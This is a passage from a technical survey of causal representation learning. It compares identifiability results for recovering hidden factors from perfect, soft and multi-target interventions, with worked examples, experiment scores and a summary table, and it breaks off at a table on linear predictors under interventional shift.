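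Ahuja and colleagues passed six or ten hidden factors through random polynomials of degree 2 or 3 to produce 200 recorded numbers per sample. The factors were either independent and uniform or followed a linear SCM with normal noise and few or many arrows. They trained on 10,000 passive samples and 10,000 interventional ones, which they divided at random among the factors. Every intervention set its target factor to 2.

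The scores are mean correlation coefficients (MCC). The MCC matches each true factor to one estimate and averages the correlations, and a perfect score here is 100. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the four combinations of dimension and degree. In the last column, an ordinary neural network replaces the polynomial decoder.

| Hidden factors | After stage one | After stage two | After stage two, network decoder |
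|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 60–73 | 99.9–100 | 92–99.6 |
| SCM with few arrows | 67–74 | 98.8–99.9 | 77–94 |
| SCM with many arrows | 70–80 | 95–99.6 | 82–92 |

Scores were low after stage one because the encoder's outputs mixed the true factors together, not because they lacked information about them. Linear regression on these outputs explained at least 97% of the variation in the true factors, as the affine result predicts. The constancy constraint then separated the factors. The network decoder did worst on polynomials of degree 3, where the relation after stage one was also further from affine.

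The interventional data seem to have helped in the first stage too. With ten factors, many arrows and degree 3, linear regression explained 72% of the variation after training on passive data alone, and 97% after training on both passive and interventional data. An alternative second stage that used only passive data and assumed independent support scored between 59 and 73 on the two kinds of SCM. The factors in these SCMs do not meet that method's assumptions.

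The theorem does not apply to ten factors and degree 3, because the polynomial has 286 terms and a matrix with 200 rows cannot have 286 linearly independent columns. The method still scored between 97 and 99.9 on these data, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary in practice.

### Why smooth mixing needs many levels

A pixel changes abruptly when the edge of a ball passes over it, so rendering an image is not a polynomial of low degree. Ahuja and colleagues extend the affine result to functions that a polynomial approximates closely. They also have a separate theorem for smooth, invertible mixing functions in general, for which one do-intervention per factor is no longer enough.

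Let z1 lie between −1 and 1, and suppose an encoder returns z1 correctly along with

ẑ2 = z2 + 0.5·(z2 − 3)·z1.

We can recover z2 from these two outputs, so a flexible decoder can reconstruct every image. In data from do(Z2 = 3), the second term vanishes and ẑ2 is always 3, as the constraint requires. But in images with z2 = 0, ẑ2 equals −1.5·z1, which depends only on the wrong factor. With polynomial mixing, the first step excludes this encoder because its output includes the product z1·z2. Without that step, the constraint restricts the encoder only where z2 is 3.

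A second dataset from do(Z2 = 0) excludes this particular encoder, since ẑ2 varies there. It does not exclude

ẑ2 = z2 + 0.2·z2·(z2 − 3)·z1,

which is constant at both levels and still lets us recover z2 anywhere between them. The error is smaller, though. The coefficient of z1 is largest halfway between the levels, where it is −0.45, compared with −1.5 in the first encoder at z2 = 0.

The general theorem bounds how strongly the output responds to the other factors. This response is zero at each level of the target that the experimenter has tried. If L is a bound on the second derivatives of the map from true to estimated factors, the response grows by at most L for each unit that the target moves away from such a level. For example, if the target has a range of length 1 and L is 2, keeping the response below 0.1 requires every possible value to lie within 0.05 of a level, which takes ten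 evenly spaced levels. The theorem, however, assumes that the experimenter draws the levels at random. For uniform draws, its formula gives about 264 draws for a 95% probability of success.

The result is weaker than the polynomial one because it is only approximate and recovers the factor only up to a function that may stretch its scale unevenly. The method also requires knowing which datasets share a target, because the learner must use the same output for all of them.

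### Tests on rendered images

Ahuja and colleagues tested this on their images of two balls, with one to nine levels for each of the four coordinates. The table gives the MCC, averaged over five random seeds.

| Levels per coordinate | Independent coordinates | Linear SCM | Nonlinear SCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 43 | 35 |
| 3 | 72 | 74 | 65 |
| 5 | 88 | 84 | 77 |
| 7 | 88 | 85 | 82 |
| 9 | 88 | 85 | 81 |

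The interventional training set had 20,000 images regardless of the number of levels, so the improvement does not come from extra data. With nine levels, each level of each coordinate had only about 560 images.

The levels were evenly spaced between 0.25 and 0.75, but the coordinates in the passive images ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. More than a third of that range therefore lies outside the tested levels, and adding levels between 0.25 and 0.75 does not help there. This may partly explain why the scores stopped rising after five to seven levels.

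The experiment departs from the theory in other ways. The encoder produced 25 numbers instead of four, because training an autoencoder with only four had caused problems. The first stage used only passive images. The theorem also assumes that, whatever value the experimenter sets a factor to, the other factors can take the same combinations of values as in passive data. This is not true of the two SCM versions. For example, if ball 1's vertical coordinate is 0.2, ball 2 can appear on the left in passive images, but not when the experimenter has set ball 1's horizontal coordinate to 0.25.

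In the second stage, a small neural network replaced the weighted sum. A standard network has its own intercepts, so with one level it can reach zero loss by giving the same output for every image. With several levels, the output must match a different number t for each level, so a constant output can't reach zero loss. The low scores in the first row may therefore partly reflect constant outputs, and not just the limits of a single level.

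The published procedure draws these numbers at random, so they may not follow the order of the levels. If the levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 receive the numbers 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4, an output that matches them falls and then rises as the coordinate increases, so two different positions can give the same output. With nine levels, random draws would almost never be in order. Scores above 80 are hard to explain unless the numbers in the experiment followed the order of the levels. In that case, the learner would have information about the factor that the theorem does not assume it has.

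These scores date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has reduced the number of datasets required by assuming more about the factors. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) assumes that the factors follow a linear SCM with normally distributed noise. It proves exact results for general nonlinear mixing with one intervention per factor, whereas Ahuja and colleagues need several per factor and get approximate results. For linear mixing, according to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Squires and colleagues showed in 2023 that one perfect intervention per factor is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. That count applies when each intervention targets a single factor. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves, for its own class of models, that if each intervention can target several factors, the number of environments can grow as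 slowly as the logarithm of the number of factors.

### Which part of the do-operator the proof uses

A do-intervention fixes the target's value, cuts the target off from its parents and leaves every other equation unchanged. Ahuja and colleagues' proof for polynomial mixing uses only the first of these properties. It requires the target to be constant and the other factors to vary freely enough, whatever their distribution, so it also applies to filtered passive data and systems with loops.

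In the running example, filtering for Z2 = 3 and setting Z2 to 3 give Z1 different distributions. But Z1, Z3, Z4 and Z5 vary in both datasets, so an output that is constant on either dataset cannot depend on any of them. The learner recovers Z2 equally well from both.

Filtering only works if someone has recorded the attribute. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) bases its theory on data selected by a condition, on the grounds that such data are more common than interventional data. One of its examples is patients who go to different hospitals depending on how severe their illness is. The constancy constraint would not work on these data as they stand, because severity still varies within each hospital.

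Another experiment shows that a change can reveal hidden factors without being a valid intervention. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) simulated three factors in a chain, with z1 affecting z2 and z2 affecting z3. They replaced z2 with an independent random value but kept z3 responding to the old value. They called this a "nintervention", and it makes no causal sense because the new z2 has no effect on z3. The distributions of z1 and z3 stayed the same, so they trained an encoder to produce outputs whose distribution also stayed the same. Those outputs explained 86% of the variation in z1 and 87% in z3, but only 6.5% in z2. Yao and colleagues conclude that finding the factors does not require causal assumptions, although finding the graph that connects them often does.

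### Recovered factors and causal claims

Ahuja and colleagues write that their method identifies "latent causal factors", and they place their work on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, the level of interventions. Their experiments use interventional data, but their theorem also holds for observational data, the first level, provided that someone can pick out the samples that share a value. The factors it recovers are causal only in the sense that the theorem assumes they are the variables of an SCM. Komanduri and colleagues define causal representation learning as learning both the variables and their causal structure, and by that definition the theorem covers only the variables.

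A learner must identify which hidden variables the data can distinguish before it can determine which cause which, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* points out. Once it has the variables, the remaining task is ordinary causal inference, which *Learning Interpretable Concepts* describes as still difficult but substantially simpler.

At that stage, the parts of the do-operator that the proof ignored matter. Suppose a learner has recovered all five factors of the running example and wants to know whether Z2 affects Z1. It compares the distribution of its Z1 estimates in the dataset where Z2 is constant with their distribution in the passive data. If the constant-Z2 dataset came from do(Z2 = 3), the two distributions match, and the learner correctly concludes that Z2 has no effect on Z1.

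If the dataset came from filtering, the mean of Z1 has moved by 1.2 standard deviations and its variance has fallen by four fifths. Neither figure depends on the unknown scale or zero point of the estimate. A learner that mistakes the dataset for a do-intervention will conclude that Z2 affects Z1, when in fact Z1 affects Z2. It will also conclude that Z2 affects Z5, although neither affects the other. Its estimates of the factors can be perfect in both cases, with an MCC of 100, so the mistake can't be detected from the estimates or their score.

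## Recovering hidden factors when the interventions are weaker or unknown

The constancy constraint in the previous section works only if an intervention holds its target at one value. If the target takes random values, or its parents keep some influence, no output of the encoder has to be constant. A learner can still compare datasets. Let p_0 be the density of the passive data and p_e the density in an environment where one mechanism has changed. The mixing function stretches both densities in the same way, so its effect cancels when we divide one by the other. Every mechanism except the target's cancels too:

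log p_e(x) − log p_0(x) = log p̃(z_i | pa_i) − log p(z_i | pa_i),

where p̃ is the target's new mechanism. A classifier can estimate the left-hand side from images alone, as in the robot-arm study described earlier, and the right-hand side depends only on the target and its parents. According to *Concept Modulation Models*, this log-density ratio underlies several identifiability proofs that researchers had developed separately. The proofs use its curvature, its slope or its value, and they make different assumptions about the mixing and the factors.

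### The inverse covariance matrix

For normally distributed factors, the log density is a quadratic expression whose coefficients come from the inverse of the covariance matrix. Take Z1 and Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 alone. Apart from a constant, their log density is −½ times

z1² + (z2 − 2·z1)² = 5·z1² − 4·z1·z2 + z2²,

which has one square for each equation of the model. The inverse covariance matrix therefore has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1). Changing one equation changes only that equation's square.

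| Dataset | Inverse covariance matrix | Change from passive data | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (5, −2), (−2, 1) | – | – |
| Variance of Z1 raised to 4 | (4.25, −2), (−2, 1) | (−0.75, 0), (0, 0) | 1 |
| Z2 drawn independently from N(0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−4, 2), (2, 0) | 2 |
| Z2 = 2·Z1 + 2·N2 | (2, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.25) | (−3, 1.5), (1.5, −0.75) | 1 |

The rank of such a matrix is the smallest number of squares, added or subtracted, that make up its quadratic expression. Raising the variance of Z1 to 4 turns z1² into z1²/4. The change is −¾·z1², a single subtracted square, so its rank is 1. Making Z2 independent of Z1 replaces (z2 − 2·z1)² with z2². This change can't be written as a single square, added or subtracted, so its rank is 2.

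Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, prove that this pattern holds for linear models in general. The change has rank one if the target has no parents and rank two if it has any, apart from an exception shown in the last row of the table. Linear mixing does not change the rank. Suppose the learner records x1 = Z1 + Z2 and x2 = Z2. The intervention on Z1 then changes the quadratic expression by −¾·(x1 − x2)². From this single square, the learner can tell that the target has no parents and that x1 − x2 is a multiple of the target.

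The learner can then find Z2 in the dataset where Z2 is independent of Z1. In that dataset, x2 and its multiples are the only weighted sums of x1 and x2 that are uncorrelated with x1 − x2. For larger systems, Squires and colleagues give an algorithm that sets aside the directions it has already found and looks for a dataset in which the rest of the change has rank one. All the parents of the target in that dataset are among the factors already found.

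The theorem of Squires and colleagues assumes that the factors follow a linear SCM without loops and that every noise term has positive variance in every dataset. The recorded data are x = G·z, where z is the vector of factors and G is a matrix with linearly independent columns. G is the same in every dataset. Each intervention changes one factor's equation, and the learner does not know which. If every intervention is also perfect, one per factor is enough to recover the graph, the interventions' targets and each factor, up to an ordering that respects the arrows. Each factor's scale remains unknown and is set by convention. The proof uses only variances and covariances, so the noise need not be normal.

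The last row of the table shows the exception. Doubling the noise in Z2 gives a change of rank one even though Z2 has a parent, because the old and new squares are both multiples of (z2 − 2·z1)². The learner would conclude that z2 − 2·z1, which is the noise N2, is a factor with no parents. The theorem therefore excludes interventions that change only the noise variance of a factor with parents. With one soft intervention of any other kind on each factor, the learner can tell which factors are ancestors of which, but not which ancestors are direct parents.

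Leaving out a single target can make recovery impossible. If the experimenter intervenes only on Z1, the pair (Z1, N2), with no arrow between them, fits both datasets as well as (Z1, Z2) does. Squires and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise with any number of factors, so the worst case requires one single-target intervention per factor, one more than when the variables are recorded directly.

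With a finite sample, the estimated change never has a rank of exactly one. Squires and colleagues treat it as rank one if its largest component accounts for at least 99% of the total. In simulations with five factors and ten recorded variables, the errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They used one million to 100 million simulated samples for a model with coefficients fitted to lung cancer cells, where the effects were weaker.

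### Nonlinear mixing of linear factors

Once the mixing is nonlinear, the covariance matrix of the pixels no longer has this simple structure, but the log-density ratio does. When the variance of Z1 rises to 4, the ratio is

log p_e(x) − log p_0(x) = 0.375·z1² − 0.69.

Images with the same ratio have the same z1 up to sign, however complicated the rendering is. For the perfect intervention on Z2, the ratio is 2·z1² − 2·z1·z2, which involves both factors. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* works through the factors from causes to effects and proves that the shapes on which each ratio is constant determine the factors up to a linear map. The results for linear mixing then apply.

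The mixing function must be injective and differentiable, with a differentiable inverse on the set of possible data. The factors must follow a linear SCM with normal noise, and each factor must be the sole target of at least one intervention. An intervention may change the target's coefficients, noise variance and mean, but may not add parents. The observational dataset is labelled as such, but the intervention targets are unknown. If all the interventions are perfect, the learner can recover the factors up to order and scale, along with the graph. If they are soft, and none changes only the noise or the mean of a factor with parents, the learner can recover only the ancestor relations.

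The paper proves that the interventions here must leave some randomness in the target, so the do-intervention that made the polynomial case simple does not work. Data from do(Z2 = 3) constrain a flexible encoder only where Z2 = 3, whereas values drawn from a normal distribution cover the target's whole range.

In the paper's 2023 experiments with five or ten factors and a neural network as the mixing function, a classifier-based method reached mean correlations between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On images of two, five and ten balls, with one interventional dataset per coordinate, it scored 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89. All the interventions in these nonlinear tests also shifted the target's mean. Without a shift, training often got stuck in a poor solution, although the theorem still guarantees that the data determine the factors.

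### Where the score changes

The score is the gradient of the log density. It has one entry per variable, which is the slope of the log density in that variable's direction. An intervention on a single target can change only the entries for the target and its parents. In the five-variable system, suppose we draw Z3 from N(0, 1) independently of Z2. This replaces the term −½(z3 − z2)² in the log density with −½·z3². The score's entry for Z2 changes by z2 − z3, the entry for Z3 changes by −z2, and the other three stay the same.

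The intervention changes the distributions of single variables at the target and further down the graph, here at Z3 and Z4. The score instead shows which variables feed into the target. The table lists the entries that change under one intervention on each factor.

| Target | Entries of the score that change |
|---|---|
| Z1 | Z1 |
| Z2 | Z1, Z2 |
| Z3 | Z2, Z3 |
| Z4 | Z3, Z4 |
| Z5 | Z1, Z5 |

The total is nine, one for each factor and one for each arrow. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a wrong unmixing generally increases this total. For Z1 and Z2 alone, the true factors give a total of three. If the learner uses their sum and difference instead, both entries change under both interventions, so the total is four. The learner therefore searches for the linear unmixing with the fewest changes, then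 infers each target's parents from the entries that change.

Some wrong answers have the same total as the true factors. Suppose the learner replaces Z4 with Z4 + Z3. An intervention on Z4 still changes two entries, so the total stays at nine. Replacing Z2 with Z2 + Z1 raises the total, because Z3 would then depend on both the new variable and Z1, and an intervention on Z3 would change three entries. In general, a factor may remain mixed with a surrounding parent, which is a parent that is also a parent of all the factor's children. In the five-variable system, the learner can isolate Z1, Z2 and Z3, but Z4 may stay mixed with Z3, and Z5 with Z1.

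Varici and colleagues prove that soft interventions let a learner recover the full graph, and the factors up to this kind of mixing. With perfect interventions, the learner can recover the factors up to order and scale, because it can also require each factor to be independent of its surrounding parents in the dataset where that factor is the target. Both results need linear mixing, a passive dataset, exactly one single-target intervention per factor, and densities that are differentiable and positive everywhere. The ratio of the target's new mechanism to its old one must also vary with each parent, and no weighted sum of the affected score entries may stay unchanged.

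The condition on weighted sums fails for linear mechanisms if a factor has two or more parents. A linear equation has the same slopes everywhere, so the old and new equations provide only two constraints, too few to prevent cancellation among a target and two parents. A sufficiently nonlinear equation has slopes that vary with the parents' values, so it provides more constraints. Varici and colleagues show that quadratic mechanisms and two-layer neural networks can meet the condition. They can therefore recover direct arrows from soft interventions, which Squires and colleagues cannot do with linear factors.

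The theory also assumes that the learner knows the scores exactly and can test whether two of them are equal. With real samples, the learner has to estimate the scores, and small errors can make every entry appear to change. The robot-arm study used the same signal with nonlinear mixing, but it had two interventions on every joint.

### Equations between densities

A further approach assumes no particular form for either the mechanisms or the mixing. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, start with two factors, where Z1 affects Z2. They suppose that a learner has found estimates ẑ1 and ẑ2 that fit a passive dataset and one perfect intervention on each factor. Write p for the true densities, q for the learner's, and a tilde for a density after an intervention. If the learner has matched the interventions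 to the right factors, then

q1(ẑ1) · q2(ẑ2 | ẑ1) = p1(z1) · p2(z2 | z1) · J

q̃1(ẑ1) · q2(ẑ2 | ẑ1) = p̃1(z1) · p2(z2 | z1) · J

q1(ẑ1) · q̃2(ẑ2) = p1(z1) · p̃2(z2) · J

where J accounts for the stretching between the two sets of coordinates. Dividing the equation for the intervention on Z1 by the passive one gives

q̃1(ẑ1) / q1(ẑ1) = p̃1(z1) / p1(z1).

The left-hand side does not depend on ẑ2. If the right-hand side always rises with z1, then changing ẑ2 alone cannot change z1, so z1 is a function of ẑ1 only. In the dataset where Z2 is the target, z2 is independent of z1, and ẑ2 is independent of ẑ1. For every value of ẑ1, the map from ẑ2 to z2 must therefore take the same input distribution to the same output distribution, which forces z2 to be a function of ẑ2 alone. The argument would fail for a general soft intervention, since the new mechanism for Z2 could still depend on Z1.

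The learner might also match the interventions to the wrong factors. Let R be the ratio p̃2(z2)/p2(z2 | z1). If the learner swapped the targets, R would have to be a function of ẑ1 alone. The learner would also attribute the intervention on Z1 to ẑ2, and intervening on ẑ2 doesn't change the distribution of its parent ẑ1. R would therefore have the same distribution in the passive data and in the data from the intervention on Z1. The theorem rules this out by assuming that some continuous function of R has different means in the two datasets, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call a genericity condition. The running example meets this condition. If the intervention on Z2 draws it from N(0, 1), the mean of log R is −2 in the passive data and −8 in the data from the intervention on Z1, which raises the variance of Z1 to 4.

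The full list of assumptions for two factors is longer. The mixing function must be differentiable with a differentiable inverse, and the densities must be differentiable and positive everywhere. Every independence between the factors must follow from the graph, and the learner must know which dataset is passive. The ratio of each new mechanism to the old one must have a non-zero slope in the target at every point. Taken literally, this last condition excludes linear mechanisms with normal noise. For Z2 in the running example, the slope of the ratio is zero along a whole line. The experiments used mechanisms of this type and still recovered the factors, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

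For more than two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each factor, and the learner must know which datasets form a pair. Both interventions remove the influence of the factor's parents, so the parents drop out of the ratio of the two datasets' densities. For normal distributions, a difference in means between the two interventions now satisfies the slope condition. The theorem doesn't need a genericity condition or a passive dataset, but the number of factors must be known. Ten factors would require 20 interventional datasets, whereas the linear methods need ten plus a passive one.

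The many-factor theorem also assumes that the pairs of interventions are known, which is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the names of the factors. The interventions are therefore less "unknown" than the paper's title suggests. In an experiment with three factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered the factors approximately using only one intervention per factor and a known causal order, so the pairs may not always be necessary.

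Under both theorems, the recovered scale of each factor may be stretched unevenly. A learner therefore cannot predict the exact value an intervention will produce, but it can measure the strength of an arrow. Von Kügelgen and colleagues measure this strength by comparing the joint distribution with the one that results from cutting the arrow and feeding the child an independent copy of the parent. For the arrow from Z1 to Z2, the strength is ½·log 5, or about 0.80, and it stays the same if the learner recovers, say, the cube of Z1 instead of Z1 itself.

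### When the parents keep some influence

With soft interventions, a learner often cannot separate a factor from its parents. Suppose a soft intervention changes Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2 to Z2 = 0.5·Z1 + N2, and the learner uses W = Z2 + Z1 in place of Z2. Then W = 3·Z1 + N2 before the intervention and W = 1.5·Z1 + N2 afterwards, which is an equally valid soft intervention on W. A perfect intervention on Z2 would rule out W, because it would make Z2 independent of Z1 but leave W dependent on Z1.

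When interventions only shift means in a linear system, a learner can even infer the causal order in reverse. Suppose Z1 causes Z2, with Z1 = N1 and Z2 = 2·Z1 + N2, where N1 and N2 are noise terms. One intervention adds 1 to Z1 and another adds 1 to Z2. A learner could instead treat N2 as the cause and Z2 as its effect, with Z2 = N2 + 2·N1. Shifting Z1 raises Z2 by 2 and leaves N2 unchanged, so it looks like an intervention on the effect. Shifting Z2 raises both N2 and Z2 by 1, so it looks like an intervention on the cause. The reversed model therefore fits both datasets perfectly. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this kind and then a condition that excludes it.

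They assume, as Ahuja and colleagues do, that the mixing is polynomial and the factors fill some region of d dimensions, so reconstruction leaves only a linear ambiguity. At least one intervention must target each factor. Each intervention must also change the distribution of its target and of every child that the target does not also reach through another of the child's parents. Each of these distributions must still change when we add to the variable any weighted sum of the other variables that are not descendants of the target. The linear example fails this condition because adding −2·Z1 to Z2 removes the effect of an intervention on Z1. If instead Z2 = Z1² + N2, changing the variance of Z1 changes the mean of Z2, and adding a multiple of Z1 cannot undo this.

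Under these assumptions, a learner can find the number of factors, the ancestor relations and which interventions share a target. It first looks for a weighted sum whose distribution changes under interventions on just one of the factors. This sum must be a factor without parents. The learner then continues down the graph.

Finding the direct arrows requires another condition. Consider three factors with arrows from Z1 to Z2, from Z1 to Z3 and from Z2 to Z3, where Z3 = (Z1 + Z2)² + N3. If the learner replaces Z2 with Z1 + Z2, the arrow from Z1 to Z3 disappears. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that, for each arrow, the cause and the effect remain dependent given the effect's other parents, whatever multiples of the cause are added to the effect and to those other parents that descend from the cause. The learner can then recover the exact graph and the targets, but still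 not each factor separately.

A learner can still predict the result of combining interventions that appear only separately in its training data, provided that they have different targets. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 108,000 cells in which biologists had increased the activity of one or two of 105 genes. They trained a model on the unaltered cells and the single-gene interventions, and predicted 112 two-gene interventions. The predictions explained 98% of the variation across all genes and 88% across the 20 genes that responded most. For some pairs, however, the model generated the wrong subpopulation of cells.

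Ahuja and colleagues have a theorem for soft interventions that uses the range of the factors instead of their distribution. It again assumes polynomial mixing, and that each factor has a finite range with no gaps near its ends. After the intervention, the target must have independent support with every factor in some set S. The learner requires one encoder output to have independent support with |S| other outputs, where |S| is the number of factors in S. The theorem guarantees that this output depends on at most d − |S| factors, and that the other |S| outputs depend on none of those factors.

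In the five-variable system with bounded noise, a perfect intervention on Z2 gives it independent support with Z1 and Z5, but generally not with its descendants Z3 and Z4, so the learner's output may mix up to three factors. Z4 has no descendants, so for an intervention on Z4, S contains the other four factors and the learner can isolate a single factor up to scale and zero point. A soft intervention works equally well if it makes the same range of values possible whatever the parents are. For bounded factors, this resolves the ambiguity between Z2 and Z2 + Z1, because after an intervention on Z2 only the range of Z2 + Z1 still shifts with Z1.

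### Matched pairs and labelled sequences

In a matched pair, every factor that the intervention does not affect keeps the same value. A learner can therefore look for outputs that stay the same within single pairs, without estimating any distributions.

The theorem by Brehmer and colleagues uses pairs of images in which the second follows a perfect intervention with an unknown target. As Ahuja and colleagues summarise it, the mixing may be any smooth invertible function, and each factor must correspond one-to-one with its noise term once its parents are fixed. A learner can then recover the factors up to their order and a separate function of each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recover the factors up to the same ambiguity, using known pairs of datasets instead of matched noise.

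CITRIS, a method that Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2022, learns from sequences of images in which causes act from one time step to the next, and from a record of which factors were intervened on at each step. It divides its outputs into groups so that each group responds to the interventions on one factor, given the previous image. It can separate two factors only if the record does not always list them together. Since a factor may have several dimensions, CITRIS recovers a group of outputs for each factor, covering the part that the interventions affect.

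### Several unknown targets at once

Interventions with several targets can reduce the number of environments needed. *Beyond identifiability*, a March 2026 paper by Inbeom Lee, Tongtong Jin and Bryon Aragam, allows each environment to have any number of unknown targets. It assumes a linear SCM and linear mixing, x = B·z, where B has linearly independent columns. Each intervention removes the influence of its targets' parents and noise, so the targets stay constant, as under do-interventions on several variables.

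For every two factors, some environment must target one but not the other, and another environment must do the reverse. Four environments are enough for the five-variable system:

| Environment | Targets | Factors that still vary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Z1, Z2, Z3 | Z4, Z5 |
| B | Z1, Z4, Z5 | Z2, Z3 |
| C | Z2, Z4 | Z1, Z3, Z5 |
| D | Z3, Z5 | Z1, Z2, Z4 |

In environment C, the recorded data vary only in the directions that Z1, Z3 and Z5 produce, and in environment D only in those that Z1, Z2 and Z4 produce. C and D therefore share only the direction of Z1, and B and D share only that of Z2. The learning algorithm is not given the targets, but it can infer them from the number of dimensions that environments share.

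By this rule, 13 environments can separate up to 1,716 factors, whereas single-target interventions would require one environment per factor. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of factors, and it could not grow more slowly even if the learner observed all the factors and targets. The theorem also requires passive data under two noise settings, and the ratio of a factor's two noise variances must be different for each factor. Under these conditions, a learner can recover the graph, the targets and the factors, up to order and scale.

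The results so far assume that the learner knows each distribution exactly. *Beyond identifiability* also bounds the error when the learner has a finite number of samples. It mentions only one earlier work with such bounds, a 2024 paper by Acartürk and colleagues on linear mixing and single-target interventions. That paper's error bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Both analyses assume that the recorded data contain no measurement noise, which would add variation in every direction.

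### Environments that nobody designed

Many real datasets differ in ways that no experimenter chose, with several mechanisms changing at once and each factor's parents still influencing it. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, a 2025 conference paper revised in April 2026, covers such cases. The intervention targets may be unknown, and the mixing may be any invertible function that is twice differentiable in both directions. Each factor must be a smooth function of its parents plus normally distributed noise, although a second theorem allows the noise level to depend on the parents.

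The proof starts with factors that have no children. If Z4 has no children, it appears in the log density only through its own equation, as a square with constant curvature. If Z4 = Z3² + N4, the log density contains −½(z4 − z3²)², whose curvature in the direction of z3 is 2·z4 − 6·z3². This curvature varies, so Z3 must have a child. After finding a factor without children, the learner identifies its parents, removes it and repeats the procedure. An earlier method that used only second derivatives could find which factors are directly connected or share a child, but not the direction of every arrow.

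The learner can recover the full graph, and each factor up to a function of itself and its surrounding parents, but this takes a large number of environments. The first, second and third derivatives of the log density must vary between environments in enough independent ways to separate their effects. For a nonlinear system with the same graph as the running example, the formula in the theorem gives at least 22 environments. The linear running example would not qualify, because the third derivatives of its log density are all zero. The paper tests the method only in simulations.

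### The results compared

The table lists the main requirements of each result. "Smooth" mixing means that the mixing function is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse, and "order and scale" includes any unknown zero point.

| Source | Intervention | Number needed | Mixing | Factors | What a learner can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Perfect, with random values | One per factor, plus passive data | Linear | Linear SCM | Graph; factors up to order and scale |
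| Squires and colleagues | Soft, but not a change of noise variance alone | One per factor, plus passive data | Linear | Linear SCM | Ancestor relations |
| *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* | Perfect, with random values | One per factor, plus passive data | Smooth | Linear SCM with normal noise | Graph; factors up to order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Perfect, with random values | One per factor, plus passive data | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear SCM | Graph; factors up to order and scale |
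| Varici and colleagues | Soft | One per factor, plus passive data | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear SCM | Graph; factors mixed with surrounding parents |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Perfect, with random values | One per factor, plus passive data | Smooth | Two factors that meet the genericity condition | Graph; factors up to order and a function of each |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Perfect, with random values | Two per factor, in known pairs | Smooth | Any known number | Graph; factors up to order and a function of each |
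| Zhang and colleagues | Soft | At least one per factor, plus passive data | Polynomial | No cancellation of effects in weighted sums | Graph and targets, but not separate factors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Soft, with independent support | One, plus passive data | Polynomial | Finite ranges | Groups of factors that do not mix with each other |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Perfect, in matched pairs | Pairs that cover every factor | Smooth | One-to-one with their noise, given the parents | Graph; factors up to order and a function of each |
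| CITRIS | Any, with recorded targets | Enough steps to tell the targets apart | Invertible | Causes act from one time step to the next | One block of outputs per factor |
| *Beyond identifiability* | Several unknown targets held constant | About the logarithm of the number of factors, plus passive data under two noise settings | Linear | Linear SCM | Graph and targets; factors up to order and scale |
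| *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* | Any changes of mechanism, with one or more unknown targets | At least 22 environments for a graph like the running example's | Smooth | Nonlinear SCM with additive normal noise | Graph; factors mixed with surrounding parents |

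## Training predictors that stay accurate under intervention

In some projects, each training image is labeled with the values of its factors, and the experimenter knows which factors cause which. The learner doesn't have to discover the factors, as it did in the previous two sections, but it can still fail under intervention. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) study this case in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness Against Interventional Distribution Shift*. They want a separate representation of each factor that remains a good basis for prediction when someone intervenes on a different factor.

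### Predicting a cause from its effect

Suppose A causes B and both leave traces in the data. In passive data, the traces of B carry information about A, so using them makes a predictor of A more accurate. Once someone sets B independently of A, those traces carry no information about A, but the predictor still uses them.

Sreekumar and Boddeti use a synthetic dataset called Windmill to show that a predictor can be accurate on passive data but much less accurate under intervention. Each data point is a position in the plane that depends on two binary variables, A and B. A determines which of the windmill's curved blades the point lies on. B determines whether the point is near the centre or far out, which is a simpler pattern to learn. A causes B in the passive data, and the intervention sets B by a fair coin flip. When 1% of the training data was interventional, ordinary training on all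 the samples produced a model that predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on passive data and 58.56% under intervention.

They then trained many networks of different sizes and measured how far accuracy fell under intervention and how strongly the representation of A still depended on the representation of B. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.81. Every network with a large fall in accuracy also had strongly dependent representations, but some networks with such representations lost little accuracy.

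### The linear case

A small example shows why ordinary training makes this mistake even with unlimited data. Let B = A in passive data, and let the learner see two features,

X_A = A + U_A and X_B = B + U_B,

where A and the two noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Under intervention, B is a fresh random variable with variance 1, independent of A. The learner predicts A as ψ1·X_A + ψ2·X_B. Its expected squared error is

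passive: (1 − ψ1 − ψ2)² + ψ1² + ψ2²

interventional: (1 − ψ1)² + ψ1² + 2·ψ2².

In passive data both features are noisy readings of A, so using both reduces the noise. Under intervention, any weight on X_B only adds error. If a share β of the training data is interventional, ordinary least squares minimises (1 − β) times the passive error plus β times the interventional error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

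2·ψ1 + (1 − β)·ψ2 = 1

(1 − β)·ψ1 + 2·ψ2 = 1 − β.

| Predictor of A | Weight on X_A | Weight on X_B | Passive error | Interventional error |
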